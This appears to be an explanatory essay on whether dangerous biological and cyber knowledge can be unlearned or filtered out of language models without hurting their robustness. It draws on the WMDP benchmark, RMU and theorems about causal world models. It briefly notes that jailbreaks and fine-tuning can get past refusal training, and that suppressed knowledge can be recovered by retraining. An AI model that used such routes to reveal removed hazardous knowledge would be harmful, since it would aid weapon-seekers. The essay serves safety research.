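# Can dangerous knowledge be removed from an AI model without losing robust generalization?

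## What it means to remove knowledge, and what it means to generalize robustly

Large language models acquire their abilities from enormous collections of writing, some of which could help a person build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers can try to make a model ignorant of this material by keeping it out of the training data or by changing the model after training, which researchers call unlearning. Since 2024, theorists have proved that an agent that performs well under a wide range of changes in its environment must have learned how that environment works. Making a model ignorant of one part of the world may therefore conflict with keeping it dependable in unfamiliar conditions.

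Suppose a hospital uses a model to advise doctors during an outbreak of a disease that nobody there has treated before. Good advice depends on how the pathogen spreads, whom it harms most and what a given drug will do to it. But the same model must not help anyone start an outbreak. Google DeepMind (2026) and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs have set out plans to use AI to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid what country they were in and sought its Claude model's help with making pathogens or toxins more potent.

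The knowledge behind the two uses overlaps. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, sort biology into levels of hazard, from textbook facts about the cell to a recipe for smallpox. Expert virology lies in between, including reverse genetics, the laboratory protocols for reconstructing viruses. They also count the engineering of viral vectors as a hazard, though they grant that it has large benefits for gene therapy. People disagree only about what to do with the knowledge between the two ends of this scale.

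### Where a model keeps what it knows

A language model is a neural network, which is a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. The results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. During pretraining, the developer runs text through the network, compares its prediction of each next token (a word or a piece of one) with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. Facts enter the network only through these adjustments. If many documents give 1948 as the year the World Health Organization was founded, the adjustments add up until "1948" is the likely continuation of "The World Health Organization was founded in".

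A fact stored in this way has no identifiable location in the model's parameters, so no one can find it and delete it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where an administrator can do both with an entry.

Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to train the assistant to refuse dangerous requests. Its effects can be shallow. Jain and colleagues, cited in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around the model's existing abilities and leaves them in place.

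A model that refuses to explain how to enhance a virus may still contain the explanation, and users can sometimes extract it with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past the refusal training. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of skilled attackers at about half when they had ten attempts. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can also filter what goes in and out and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. It loses those defenses with an open-weight model, one whose parameters it has published. Anyone can download the model, discard the filters and fine-tune the refusals away, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report* also found that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year. If the developer removes the dangerous knowledge before release, the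 removal at least has a chance of surviving users' changes to the model.

### A doctor changes wards

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, illustrate their theory with a doctor who moves to a new ward. The version here is slightly fuller, to cover all the terms the theory needs. In the old ward, the doctor decided who needed urgent care partly by temperature. Infection causes fever, so a high temperature usually meant infection. In the new ward, every patient has taken a drug that lowers body temperature by two degrees.

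The move is a distribution shift, a change between the conditions in which someone learned a task and those in which they carry it out. The doctor knows about the drug but cannot spend a month treating patients at random to see what happens. Robust generalization means performing well under many such shifts without retraining.

The drug is also an intervention, a change made to part of a system from outside. Richens and Everitt work mainly with local interventions, which set or transform one variable regardless of the values of the others. Subtracting two degrees from every patient's temperature is local, because it replaces each value v with f(v) = v − 2 whatever else is true of the patient. Giving the drug only to infected patients would not be local, because the change would depend on a second variable. Their theory also allows mixtures of local interventions. For example, a drug that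 works on seven patients in ten subtracts two degrees with probability 0.7 and does nothing with probability 0.3. Some shifts do not fit this scheme naturally, such as selection bias, as in a ward that admits only the sickest patients, or a change in the list of variables, which may happen when a hospital meets an entirely new pathogen.

A causal model is a graph of which variables influence which, together with the probabilities for each influence. The doctor's graph has one arrow from infection to temperature and another from the drug to temperature, and numbers go with the arrows, such as the chance of fever in an infected patient. Formally, the probability of any complete state of the ward is a product with one factor for each variable, given the variables that point to it:

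P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = P(V₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(Vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

This form is useful because an intervention on one variable changes only one factor. The drug changes how temperature responds to infection, but not how many patients are infected. A doctor who has learned only that normal temperature goes with good health will send infected people home, whereas a doctor with the causal model will treat a reading of 37 degrees as if it were 39.

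Regret measures the difference between two such doctors. It is the shortfall in expected success compared with the best possible policy in the same conditions:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

Here U is the utility, the score the agent tries to maximize. Suppose the best possible policy in the new ward sorts 90 patients in 100 correctly. A doctor who ignores the drug and gets 60 right has a regret of 30 patients per hundred, while one who corrects for the drug and gets 88 right has a regret of 2. Regret is measured against the best possible policy, which may itself do poorly. If the drug erased every sign of infection, all doctors would sort patients badly, but a doctor's regret could still be zero. In brief, the theorems show that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of local interventions must have learned an approximate causal model.

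### When is knowledge gone?

Researchers who report that a model has lost some knowledge may be using any of three standards, some much stricter than others.

Non-disclosure requires only that the model not reveal the knowledge, which can be tested by asking it questions. WMDP, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards, each with four options, so a model scoring near 25% is doing no better than chance. To avoid publishing truly hazardous information, the team used proxy questions about its precursors, neighbors and components. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) observe in *Position* that most evaluations of unlearning use a similar kind of test, counting failure to produce the reference answer as forgetting; a model that had only learned to reply "I don't know" would pass such a test.

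Retrain equivalence, the standard that Yoon and colleagues defend, compares the model after unlearning with one that never saw the data to be forgotten. Training involves chance, so two runs on identical data give different weights, and the standard therefore compares probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution as training from scratch without the data to be forgotten. In practice, researchers only require the distance between the two distributions to stay below some tolerance.

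Under this standard, a correctly unlearned model may still state a fact from F if the fact also occurs in a document outside F, because the retrained model may state it too. The unlearned model must also lose any general ability that came from F. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model that improved at mathematics by training on unauthorized solutions. If retraining without them would have produced a model that was worse at mathematics, faithful unlearning must do the same. Likewise, if some of a model's skill at treating outbreaks came from virology papers in F, it must lose that skill. Choosing F is also difficult. Bogen and colleagues point out that deletion applies to discrete pieces of data, such as one paper on designing viruses, while "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" is a pattern that a model may learn from many sources that no one would think to include in F.

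The strictest standard looks at the weights themselves. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ask whether the weights would have been any different had the answer been different. Take the question whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine a second world in which the right answer is 1949 and the training data reflect it. If unlearning has fully removed the fact, the final weights in the two worlds differ only through the randomness of training. Writing Y for the answer, θ for the original weights and U for the unlearning process, the condition is

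I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely answers it runs from 0 to 1 bit. At zero, no attack on the weights can do better than a guess, however much computing power the attacker has.

Deeb and Roger's definition covers only questions that are practically impossible to guess, because people can often guess facts from more general knowledge. Anyone who knows what the World Health Organization is, for example, can rule out a founding date a million years ago. This limit hardly matters for dates, but it matters a great deal for weapons, because some hazardous facts may follow from ordinary biology. If they do, deleting the sentences that state them would not make them impossible to guess. Deeb and Roger also concede that removal is more than safety strictly requires, since knowledge that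 is hard enough to reach might do no harm. They prefer removal because it is difficult to measure how hard knowledge is to reach, and researchers have tended to overestimate it.

A model can satisfy retrain equivalence without satisfying zero information. If a fact appears in two documents and a developer retrains without one of them, the new model satisfies retrain equivalence but still carries information about the fact. Zero information also doesn't guarantee a useful model, since even a useless network whose weights are all zero satisfies it.

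The gap between non-disclosure and zero information is wider, as an experiment by Deeb and Roger shows. They trained a model on random names paired with random birth years while holding the second half of its layers fixed, so the first half had to store the facts. Once the model answered 98% of the questions correctly, they froze the first half and applied unlearning only to the second, to remove some of the birth years and keep the rest. Accuracy fell to 35% on the targeted birth years, close to the maximum of 31% for a model that had never learned them, and stayed at 82% on the rest. But the layers that stored the facts had not changed, and a little retraining on some of the targeted birth years brought accuracy on the other targeted ones back up to 83%.

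### How developers try to remove knowledge

Unlearning after training starts with a finished model and two sets of text, one from the forget domain (the subject the model should lose) and one from the retain domain (everything it should keep). Ordinary training lowers a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct text. The oldest unlearning method, gradient ascent, raises that loss on the forget text, so the correct continuation becomes less and less probable. The loss can rise without limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point, and *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes how it can ruin a model altogether. Developers therefore usually add a second term that continues ordinary training on retain text, a variant called gradient difference. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent among the methods intended to remove knowledge,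 but add that no theory guarantees removal and no direct evidence demonstrates it.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, works on the network's internal activity instead of its answers. As text passes through a layer, the network computes a long list of numbers, a vector h, which represents the text at that stage. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) summarizes the method: fine-tuning pushes the vectors for forget text towards a random direction and keeps the vectors for retain text close to those of the original model. The quantity to minimize is

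‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(retain text) − h_original(retain text)‖²

averaged over both bodies of text. The random direction u stays fixed throughout, c sets how far along it the vectors should go, and α sets how much weight preservation gets. Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the subject is, say, dangerous virology. Ren and colleagues count RMU as suppression, meaning that it stops a model from showing knowledge that may still be in its weights.

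The other family of methods intervenes during pretraining. Data filtering leaves selected text out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues search each document for terms from a blocklist, and in the fuller version of their filter they then run a small classifier on every document that contains two or more of them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering has to happen before the expensive part of training, and in 2024 Deeb and Roger dismissed filtering and rerunning pretraining as impractical. By the end of 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, named OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers adopting filtering.

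Filters make mistakes, however. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of its targets, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Their alternative, a form of routing, reserves a small part of the network's weights for the dangerous subject. Text labeled as dangerous updates only those weights. Ordinary text is processed with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them, and text of uncertain status can update all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. This tends to remove most of what the model learned from unlabeled dangerous text too, because that text also mostly affects the reserved weights, whereas dangerous text that a filter misses can affect any part of the network.

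### Two views

One view is that removing dangerous knowledge must reduce robustness. It builds on Richens and Everitt's point that a causal model of an environment can be used to pursue any objective in it, so whatever a doctor must understand to stop an outbreak would also help someone start one.

The opposing view is that dangerous knowledge is a narrow part of what a model learns and that a developer can leave it out without harming the rest. The evidence comes from experiments in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered text on dual-use biology out of pretraining data and observed no decline in unrelated abilities.

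The two views differ on three points. The first is how separable the knowledge is, which depends on entanglement, the degree to which two subjects share the same internal structure in a network. The second is whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it. If the knowledge is still in the weights, the unlearned model never became ignorant, so its good performance under new conditions doesn't show that ignorance and robustness are compatible. The third is whether a model can rebuild the removed knowledge by reasoning from the general biology it was allowed to keep.

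## What the theorems prove about robust agents

The view that removal must reduce robustness rests on a proof about agents in general rather than on experiments with language models. Richens and Everitt show that if an agent decides well under enough changes to its environment, an observer can reconstruct the environment's causal model from those decisions alone. The proof holds regardless of how the agent works internally or how it was trained. But how strongly it supports the view depends heavily on how many changes are enough and how good the decisions have to be.

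### The decision task

In this setting, an agent makes a single decision, D, and receives a utility, U, which depends on the decision and on some variables in the environment. The agent may observe some of these variables before deciding. A policy assigns a decision to each possible observation. When the environment shifts, the agent knows what has changed, like the doctor on the new ward. Real agents often have to detect shifts themselves, which is harder and so takes at least as much knowledge.

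Suppose a contaminant gets into 5% of the batches at a chemical plant. A contaminated batch is unstable with probability 0.8 and a clean one with probability 0.1. Writing X = 1 for contamination and Y = 1 for instability:

P(X=1) = 0.05, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8, P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.1

An operator who cannot measure either variable must decide whether to run each batch or shut it down. The loss is 0.3 for shutting down, 1 for running an unstable batch, and 0 for running a stable one. Ordinarily 13.5% of batches are unstable (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1), so running has an average loss of 0.135 and is the better choice.

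One of Richens and Everitt's two assumptions about the task is that the decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine the utility. For example, the operator's choice changes what the plant pays, but not whether the batch was unstable. Classification and prediction tasks usually satisfy this assumption. Most control tasks do not, because actions such as a robot's movements change the situation it will face next.

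The other assumption, domain dependence, is that the best policy depends on the environment. If running an unstable batch caused a loss of only 0.2, running would always lead to a smaller loss than shutting down. An operator could then make perfect decisions in every possible version of the plant without knowing about the contaminant.

Theorem 1 concerns a perfect agent, whose policy is optimal under every local intervention and every mixture of them. For almost all tasks that meet the two assumptions, the agent's policies determine the causal graph over every variable upstream of the utility, along with all its probabilities. These variables include ones the agent never observes and ones that matter only as evidence, such as a pressure gauge that the operator reads before deciding. The theorem does not cover variables that make no difference to the utility. For example, if unstable batches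 also stained the tank, but the stain did no harm and nobody looked at it, a perfect operator would not need to know about stains.

The words "almost all" exclude some coincidences. For example, a contaminant might make a plant's output more variable without changing its average, so an agent that cares only about the average would have no reason to respond to it. Such cases require an exact numerical balance, which would have zero probability of occurring if an environment's probabilities were drawn at random from a smooth distribution.

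### How a decision reveals a probability

Imagine an observer who knows the costs at the plant and the list of variables, but none of the probabilities. The observer can describe any shift to the operator and ask what the operator would do. To find P(Y=1 | X=1), the observer proposes a mixture: with probability r someone contaminates the batch (sets X = 1), and otherwise someone stabilizes it (sets Y = 0). A batch can now be unstable only if it was contaminated, so running costs 0.8r on average, while shutting down still costs 0.3. An optimal operator runs the batch when r is small and shuts it down when r is close to 1. The switch comes where the two costs are equal:

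0.8r = 0.3, so r = 0.375

The observer does not know the 0.8, but can see that the operator switches at 0.375, and 0.3 / 0.375 = 0.8.

This works because each decision's expected loss changes linearly with r, so the ranking of any two decisions can switch only once. It also requires two interventions with different best decisions, which domain dependence guarantees the observer can find.

For clean batches, setting X = 0 favors running, so the observer instead mixes it with setting Y = 1, which favors shutting down. The expected loss from running is then 0.1r + (1 − r), the agent switches at r ≈ 0.778, and similar arithmetic gives 0.1. Since 0.8 and 0.1 differ, contamination affects stability, and the observer can draw an arrow from X to Y.

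That leaves the question of how often contamination happens. The observer mixes "leave the plant alone" with "set Y = 1". The operator switches at about r = 0.809, which reveals that 13.5% of untouched batches are unstable. Only one number is still missing, the frequency of contamination p:

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.135, so p = 0.05

The general proof uses the same method. It starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works back to their causes, then to the causes of those. The result is surprising because the observer sees only a series of choices between running and shutting down, yet can infer from them the frequency of a contaminant that neither the operator nor the observer has ever measured.

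### Agents that make mistakes

No real agent is optimal under every shift, so the more useful result is Theorem 2, which allows a regret of up to δ under each one. The observer can then recover an approximate causal model, in which every probability satisfies

|P′(v | parents) − P(v | parents)| ≤ γ(δ)

where P′ is the recovered value and P the true one. The error bound γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero, and for small δ it grows in proportion to δ.

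Suppose the operator's regret can be as high as 0.05. The operator may then keep running batches until running costs 0.05 more than shutting down, or may stop when it still costs 0.05 less. The switch can come anywhere between r = 0.3125 and r = 0.4375. An observer who divides 0.3 by the observed value will get an estimate between about 0.69 and 0.96, when the truth is 0.8. If the regret is at most 0.025, the range narrows to between about 0.74 and 0.87. In general the switch lies within

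r* × (1 ± δ/Δ₀)

where r* is the optimal switching point and Δ₀ is how much the wrong decision would cost under the second intervention, here 0.3. Mistakes therefore blur the picture most when the stakes are low compared with the regret.

Estimates become less precise for variables further upstream. Suppose the observer knows the 0.8 and the 0.1 exactly and wants only the frequency of contamination. With a regret of 0.05, the estimated share of unstable batches can fall anywhere between about 7% and 19%, so the estimated frequency of contamination can fall anywhere between zero and about 13%. An operator with this much regret could therefore act as if contamination never happened, but would still have to know its effects when told that it had occurred.

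The recovered graph can omit weak causal links. If contamination raised the chance of instability only from 0.1 to 0.15, the estimate for clean batches could lie between 0.03 and 0.16, and the estimate for contaminated batches between 0.08 and 0.21. Because these ranges overlap, the observer could not tell whether contamination mattered. Richens and Everitt leave out the arrows for such links, so the graph contains no false arrows.

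They also tested the method on 1,000 small simulated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and one yes-or-no decision. Even when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method found the right direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the worst-case bounds are pessimistic, at least for environments this simple.

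Theorem 3 proves the converse, that a causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility that depends on the same variables, including under shifts that are not local. If the model's probabilities are off by at most ε, the policy's regret grows in proportion to ε when ε is small. Together, Theorems 2 and 3 supply the premise of the argument against removal, which is that an agent robust enough at one task has the information for every other task in that environment.

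Theorems 1 and 2 apply only to agents that are robust to local interventions on every variable in the environment, which Richens and Everitt acknowledge is a limitation. They expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to still learn a causal model, though a less complete one, and they do not work out which parts would be missing.

### What the training data must contain

An agent's policies come from its training data and the assumptions of its learning method. If the policies determine the causal model, the data and assumptions must determine it too. An agent therefore cannot be robust to all these shifts if its training leaves the causal model undetermined.

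Suppose a new operator has perfect records of which past batches were contaminated and which were unstable, but has never seen anyone intervene. The records fit two models equally well: the true one, in which contamination makes batches unstable, and a false one, in which unstable batches corrode the tank and release the contaminant. Someone then announces that contaminant will be added to every batch from today.

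| | Contamination causes instability | Instability causes contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable batches in the records | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Unstable batches once all have contaminant added | 80% | 13.5% |
| Cheaper decision | Shut down (0.3 against 0.8) | Run (0.135 against 0.3) |

The operator must choose without knowing which column is true. Running risks a regret of 0.5, and shutting down risks one of 0.165. Choosing at random in the best proportions still leaves a worst-case regret of about 0.12. No number of extra records of the same kind would help.

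A little data from the changed environment might show which column is right. If someone stabilized every batch and contamination stayed at 5%, the first column would be right, and if it fell to about 1%, the second would be. Extra assumptions about how causes produce their effects can also settle the causal direction in some cases. Richens and Everitt therefore say that learning to cope with new environments contains a hidden problem of causal discovery. An agent has an incentive to learn the causal model because it cannot generalize without one, but it cannot learn the model if the data never contained the necessary information.

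### Agents that pursue many goals

A language model assistant receives many different instructions, often in much the same environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a second theorem for this kind of generality. Unlike the earlier theorems, it covers tasks in which the agent's actions change the environment.

The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes an action a in state s, the environment moves to a state s′ with some probability P. The agent can see the current state, it can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the workshop, then press the button", or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. A world model here is an estimate of P for every state, action and next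 state.

The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. So δ is now a proportion: an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as a perfect one would. An observer who knows only which action the agent chooses for each goal can then estimate every P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

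This proof also uses the point at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose a robot has a lever that sometimes opens a door, and an observer wants to know how often it works. The observer offers the robot a choice of two goals. It can press button A and then pull the lever 25 times, with the door opening at most k times, or press button B and then pull the lever 25 times, with the door opening more than k times. After pressing a button, the robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its best choice is the button for the more likely outcome. When k is 0 it should press B, unless the lever hardly ever works, and when k is 25 it should press A. If a perfect robot switches from B to A at k = 15, the lever opens the door about 15 times in 25, or 60% of the time.

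Twenty-five pulls make a goal of depth 51, because each pull takes two subgoals and the button takes one. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound for an event with P = 0.5 is about 0.105, which is informative. For P = 0.01 it is about 0.021, twice the probability itself. This is because a lever that works 1% of the time will fail on all 25 pulls in 78% of attempts, so the robot should bet on no openings, just as it would if the lever were disconnected. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with some regret or a limited horizon may need only a sparse model that covers common transitions and omits rare ones.

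Longer goals require more knowledge, even from an agent that often fails. An agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 451 has the same error bound as one that achieves 90% at depth 51. Myopic agents optimize only for the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect one need not have learned a world model. For example, an agent trying to open a door at the first attempt only needs to know which of two levers works more often. It would choose the same lever whether the two worked 90% and 10% of the time or 3% and 2%, so its choice puts no bound on either probability.

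The theorem's assumption that the agent does fairly well on every goal is demanding, so the team also tested agents that violate it. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random behavior in it. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals, but every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The recovered world models were still accurate on average, and their average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the bound predicts for agents that meet the assumption.

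Richens and colleagues infer that generalizing to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than generalizing to new goals. Suppose the state of the chemical plant each hour records both contamination and instability. The transition probabilities give the chance of each combination in the next hour, and an agent that knows them can plan for any goal of the kind the theorem covers. But almost any set of transition probabilities is consistent with either contamination causing instability within the same hour or instability causing contamination. An agent would need to know which causes which to cope with a new filter that removes the contaminant. Success at a wide variety of tasks in familiar conditions is thus weaker evidence of causal knowledge than success under changed conditions.

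### Random choices, hidden states and average performance

The theorem about goals assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and can see the state of its environment. Language models usually satisfy neither condition, because they sample their outputs at random and see only what is in their input. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though with some drawbacks.

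If the agent may choose at random, the theorem applies only when δ is below one half. An agent that flips a coin between buttons A and B succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, yet the observer learns nothing from its choices. When δ is below one half, the observer can look for the point at which the agent starts to favor A. Allowing random choices still weakens the guarantee. For 25 pulls, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound rises from about 0.105 to about 0.19.

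The extension to hidden states assumes that the agent sees only observations while its goals refer to the true states, so it can achieve a goal without ever finding out. In the proof, the best agent makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random until it has made enough attempts. It has to know which outcome is more likely, but it doesn't have to know how to navigate. Cifuentes points out that the result would fail if the goals referred to observations. In a world where every state looks the same, an agent could achieve all such goals perfectly without knowing anything about the underlying states.

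The third improvement is that the agent has to succeed at fewer goals. The original theorem assumes success at every goal up to a given depth, although its proof uses only a small fraction of them. For agents that do not randomize, Cifuentes assumes success only at goals with two alternatives, such as "open the door once, or fail to open it 25 times in a row". The probabilities can still be recovered, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n. An agent can therefore be much less general than the original theorem assumes and still have a world model.

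A different relaxation comes from Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, who replaces the regret on each goal with the average over a set of tests. Each test is in effect a bet on whether something will happen more or less often than a given number of times. If m is the distance between the true probability of winning and one half, and w is the agent's probability of betting the wrong way, the regret is

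δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

An agent with a regret of 0.1 on a bet with a 75% favorite can back the wrong side at most 15% of the time. When the odds are 51 to 49, the same regret puts no limit on how often the agent backs the wrong side, so close bets reveal little. Averaging over many bets bounds the average error of the recovered model.

A bound on average regret allows an agent to be ignorant of a small part of its environment. An agent that is perfect on 99% of the tests and fails completely on the rest has an average regret of only 0.01, yet it may not know how the environment works where it fails. Nayebi similarly points out that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. If a dangerous subject were only a small part of the environment, low average regret alone would not prove that the agent understood it.

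Nayebi also shows that an observer can learn what happens after each action, but not in general what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. At the plant, an observer can learn that contaminated batches are unstable 80% of the time and clean ones 10%. But among the contaminated batches that turned out unstable, the share that would have been unstable even without contamination could be anything from zero to one in eight. Optimal decisions do not depend on this share, so an observer cannot infer it from them.

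*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must work out from its own experience which environment it is in. Suppose two plants have identical gauges, but the same reading means "run" in one and "shut down" in the other. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memory contents in each when it sees that reading. How different they must be depends on how much the choice of action matters. If the agent nearly always encounters the reading, delays hardly matter, the right action is better by 0.5, and the agent falls short of the best possible result by at most 0.05, then the two distributions of memory contents must differ by at least about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. To show that an observer can also read the plant's dynamics from the memory, Yamin and colleagues need the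 further condition that the memory can predict the value of each action for a set of additional goals. They also report that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended Richens and Everitt's result to sequences of decisions that affect the environment, which removes one of its two main assumptions.

### The good regulator theorem

The idea that control requires a model predates these proofs. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, usually summarized as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem shows much less. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model because it assigns an action to every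 state, but it may assign the same action to all of them. For example, if a certain valve at a plant should always stay open, a valve that has rusted open is a good regulator and, on this interpretation, a model of the plant.

The newer theorems rule out the rusted valve, a constant policy, by requiring good performance across conditions or goals that call for different actions. An observer can recover probabilities that predict what the environment will do, which is much closer to a model in the ordinary sense. The results also cover agents that make mistakes, and they bound how inaccurate the recovered model can be for a given level of regret. Nayebi attributes the old theorem's weakness to short horizons. A constant policy can be good enough for immediate control, but it fails when an agent has to coordinate several steps.

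### What "learned" means

Richens and Everitt use "learned a causal model" to mean that an agent's policies are informationally equivalent to one, so an observer could work out from the policies anything they could work out from the model. A printed table with the right decision for every possible mixture of interventions at the plant would meet this definition, because an observer could look up where the decision changes, which is at 0.375, and divide.

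The theorems therefore don't show whether the number 0.8 is stored anywhere inside the agent, in one place or spread over many, or whether the agent uses anything like a causal graph when it decides. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it, for example in planning. Evidence about storage and use has to come from inside the network. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Li's team found a representation of the board in the model's internal activity, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match.

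Even so, "recoverable from behavior" is a substantial claim, because a model computes its behavior from its weights and input. If the input does not supply the 0.8, a model that switches at 0.375 for the right reasons cannot meet Deeb and Roger's standard of zero information about the 0.8, wherever that information is stored.

The recovery also requires the observer to know the agent's policy in a large range of shifted environments, while users and evaluators generally see a much smaller sample. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt examine what such a sample reveals if one assumes only that the agent is competent. They can bound what the agent will do after a shift but often cannot predict it definitely, and they prove that the bounds cannot be tightened without further assumptions. Someone who watched an optimal operator run ordinary batches all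 year would learn only that at most 30% of the batches were unstable.

The theorems let researchers infer knowledge from robust success, but bad performance doesn't prove ignorance. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with an accurate world model may still fail at its goals because it plans badly. Their method could then miss knowledge that researchers might find by examining the network's internal activity.

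## The view that removing knowledge must cost robustness

Richens and Everitt do not discuss unlearning, and no published work appears to derive a limit on removing knowledge from their theorems. The argument below is a reconstruction that combines their results into the strongest case that a model cannot be both ignorant of dangerous knowledge and robust.

1. If a model does a useful task with low regret under every local intervention, its behavior carries the information in an approximate causal model of everything upstream of that task's utility.
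2. That causal model is enough to find a good policy for any other utility that depends on the same variables.
3. Some harmful tasks depend on the same variables as useful ones.
4. A model that is robust at such a useful task therefore contains the information that the harmful task requires.
5. If a developer deletes that information, the model can no longer have low regret at the useful task under every intervention.

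The first two premises come from Theorems 2 and 3. Whether harmful and useful tasks share variables is an empirical question that people have to settle separately for each subject. The conclusion about deletion follows from the contrapositive of Theorem 2. If regret stayed within δ under every intervention, an observer could recover each probability to within γ(δ), so a model that carries too little information for this must have regret above δ under at least one intervention.

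*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) later extended the first premise to agents whose actions change the environment, such as factory robots. Training a model only on innocent tasks may not keep dangerous knowledge out of it. Richens and colleagues point out that some sets of simple tasks require enough knowledge of an environment to support, in principle, any other task in it.

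### What deletion costs at the chemical plant

A saboteur at the chemical plant wants unstable batches, so it helps them to know that contamination raises the chance of instability from 10% to 80%. An operator trying to run batches safely needs the same fact to respond to a leak of the contaminant. Suppose the operator is an AI model and a developer deletes this fact, so that the model retains only the overall risk of instability, 13.5%.

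On ordinary days the deletion makes no difference, because running is the better choice anyway. Then a faulty pipe starts to contaminate every batch. Someone tells the model, but it no longer knows that contamination matters and keeps running. Its average loss is now 0.8, when shutting down would cost 0.3, so its regret is

0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5

A developer who had tested the model only under ordinary conditions would have found no side effects at all.

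A more cautious model might shut down whenever anyone mentioned contamination. If q is the share of contaminated batches, the risk of instability is 0.1 + 0.7q. Shutting down has the lower expected loss when this risk is above 0.3, which happens when q is above 2/7, or about 29%.

| Contaminated batches | Risk of instability | Regret of always running | Regret of always shutting down |
|---|---|---|---|
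| 0% | 10% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5% (ordinary) | 13.5% | 0 | 0.165 |
| 10% | 17% | 0 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.15 | 0 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.5 | 0 |

Always shutting down limits the regret to 0.2, but the plant stands idle even when there is no contaminant. A model that runs two in seven batches, chosen at random, never has a regret above 1/7, or about 0.14. No policy that ignores the contamination rate can guarantee a lower limit.

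### The doctor and the outbreak

Richens and Everitt's example of the doctor who changes wards is closer to real uses of AI. They conclude that any medical AI that handles such changes as well as a doctor must have learned roughly how treatments affect diseases and how diseases cause symptoms, and that the better it performs, the more accurate its causal model must be.

Suppose a hospital moves such an AI to a ward for outbreak patients. Judging their risk requires knowing whom the disease harms most and which drugs fail against it, which someone planning an attack would also want to know. In the extreme case, the harmful task's utility function is the useful task's with its sign reversed. The two tasks then depend on the same variables, and a causal model that identifies the treatment with the best expected outcome also identifies the one with the worst.

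### Related arguments about unlearning

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without using the theorems. They warn that removing dual-use knowledge can create blind spots. A model that has lost its detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities, for example, might fail to recognize and avoid similar ones in new contexts. Its regret would then rise after a distribution shift, as the argument from the theorems predicts. They present this failure as a possibility, not an experimental result.

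They also distinguish knowledge, such as a single fact, from capabilities, which arise when many pieces of knowledge work together, sometimes across several fields. Harmless pieces of knowledge can combine into a harmful capability. To prevent this, a developer might have to delete harmless knowledge that many useful tasks require.

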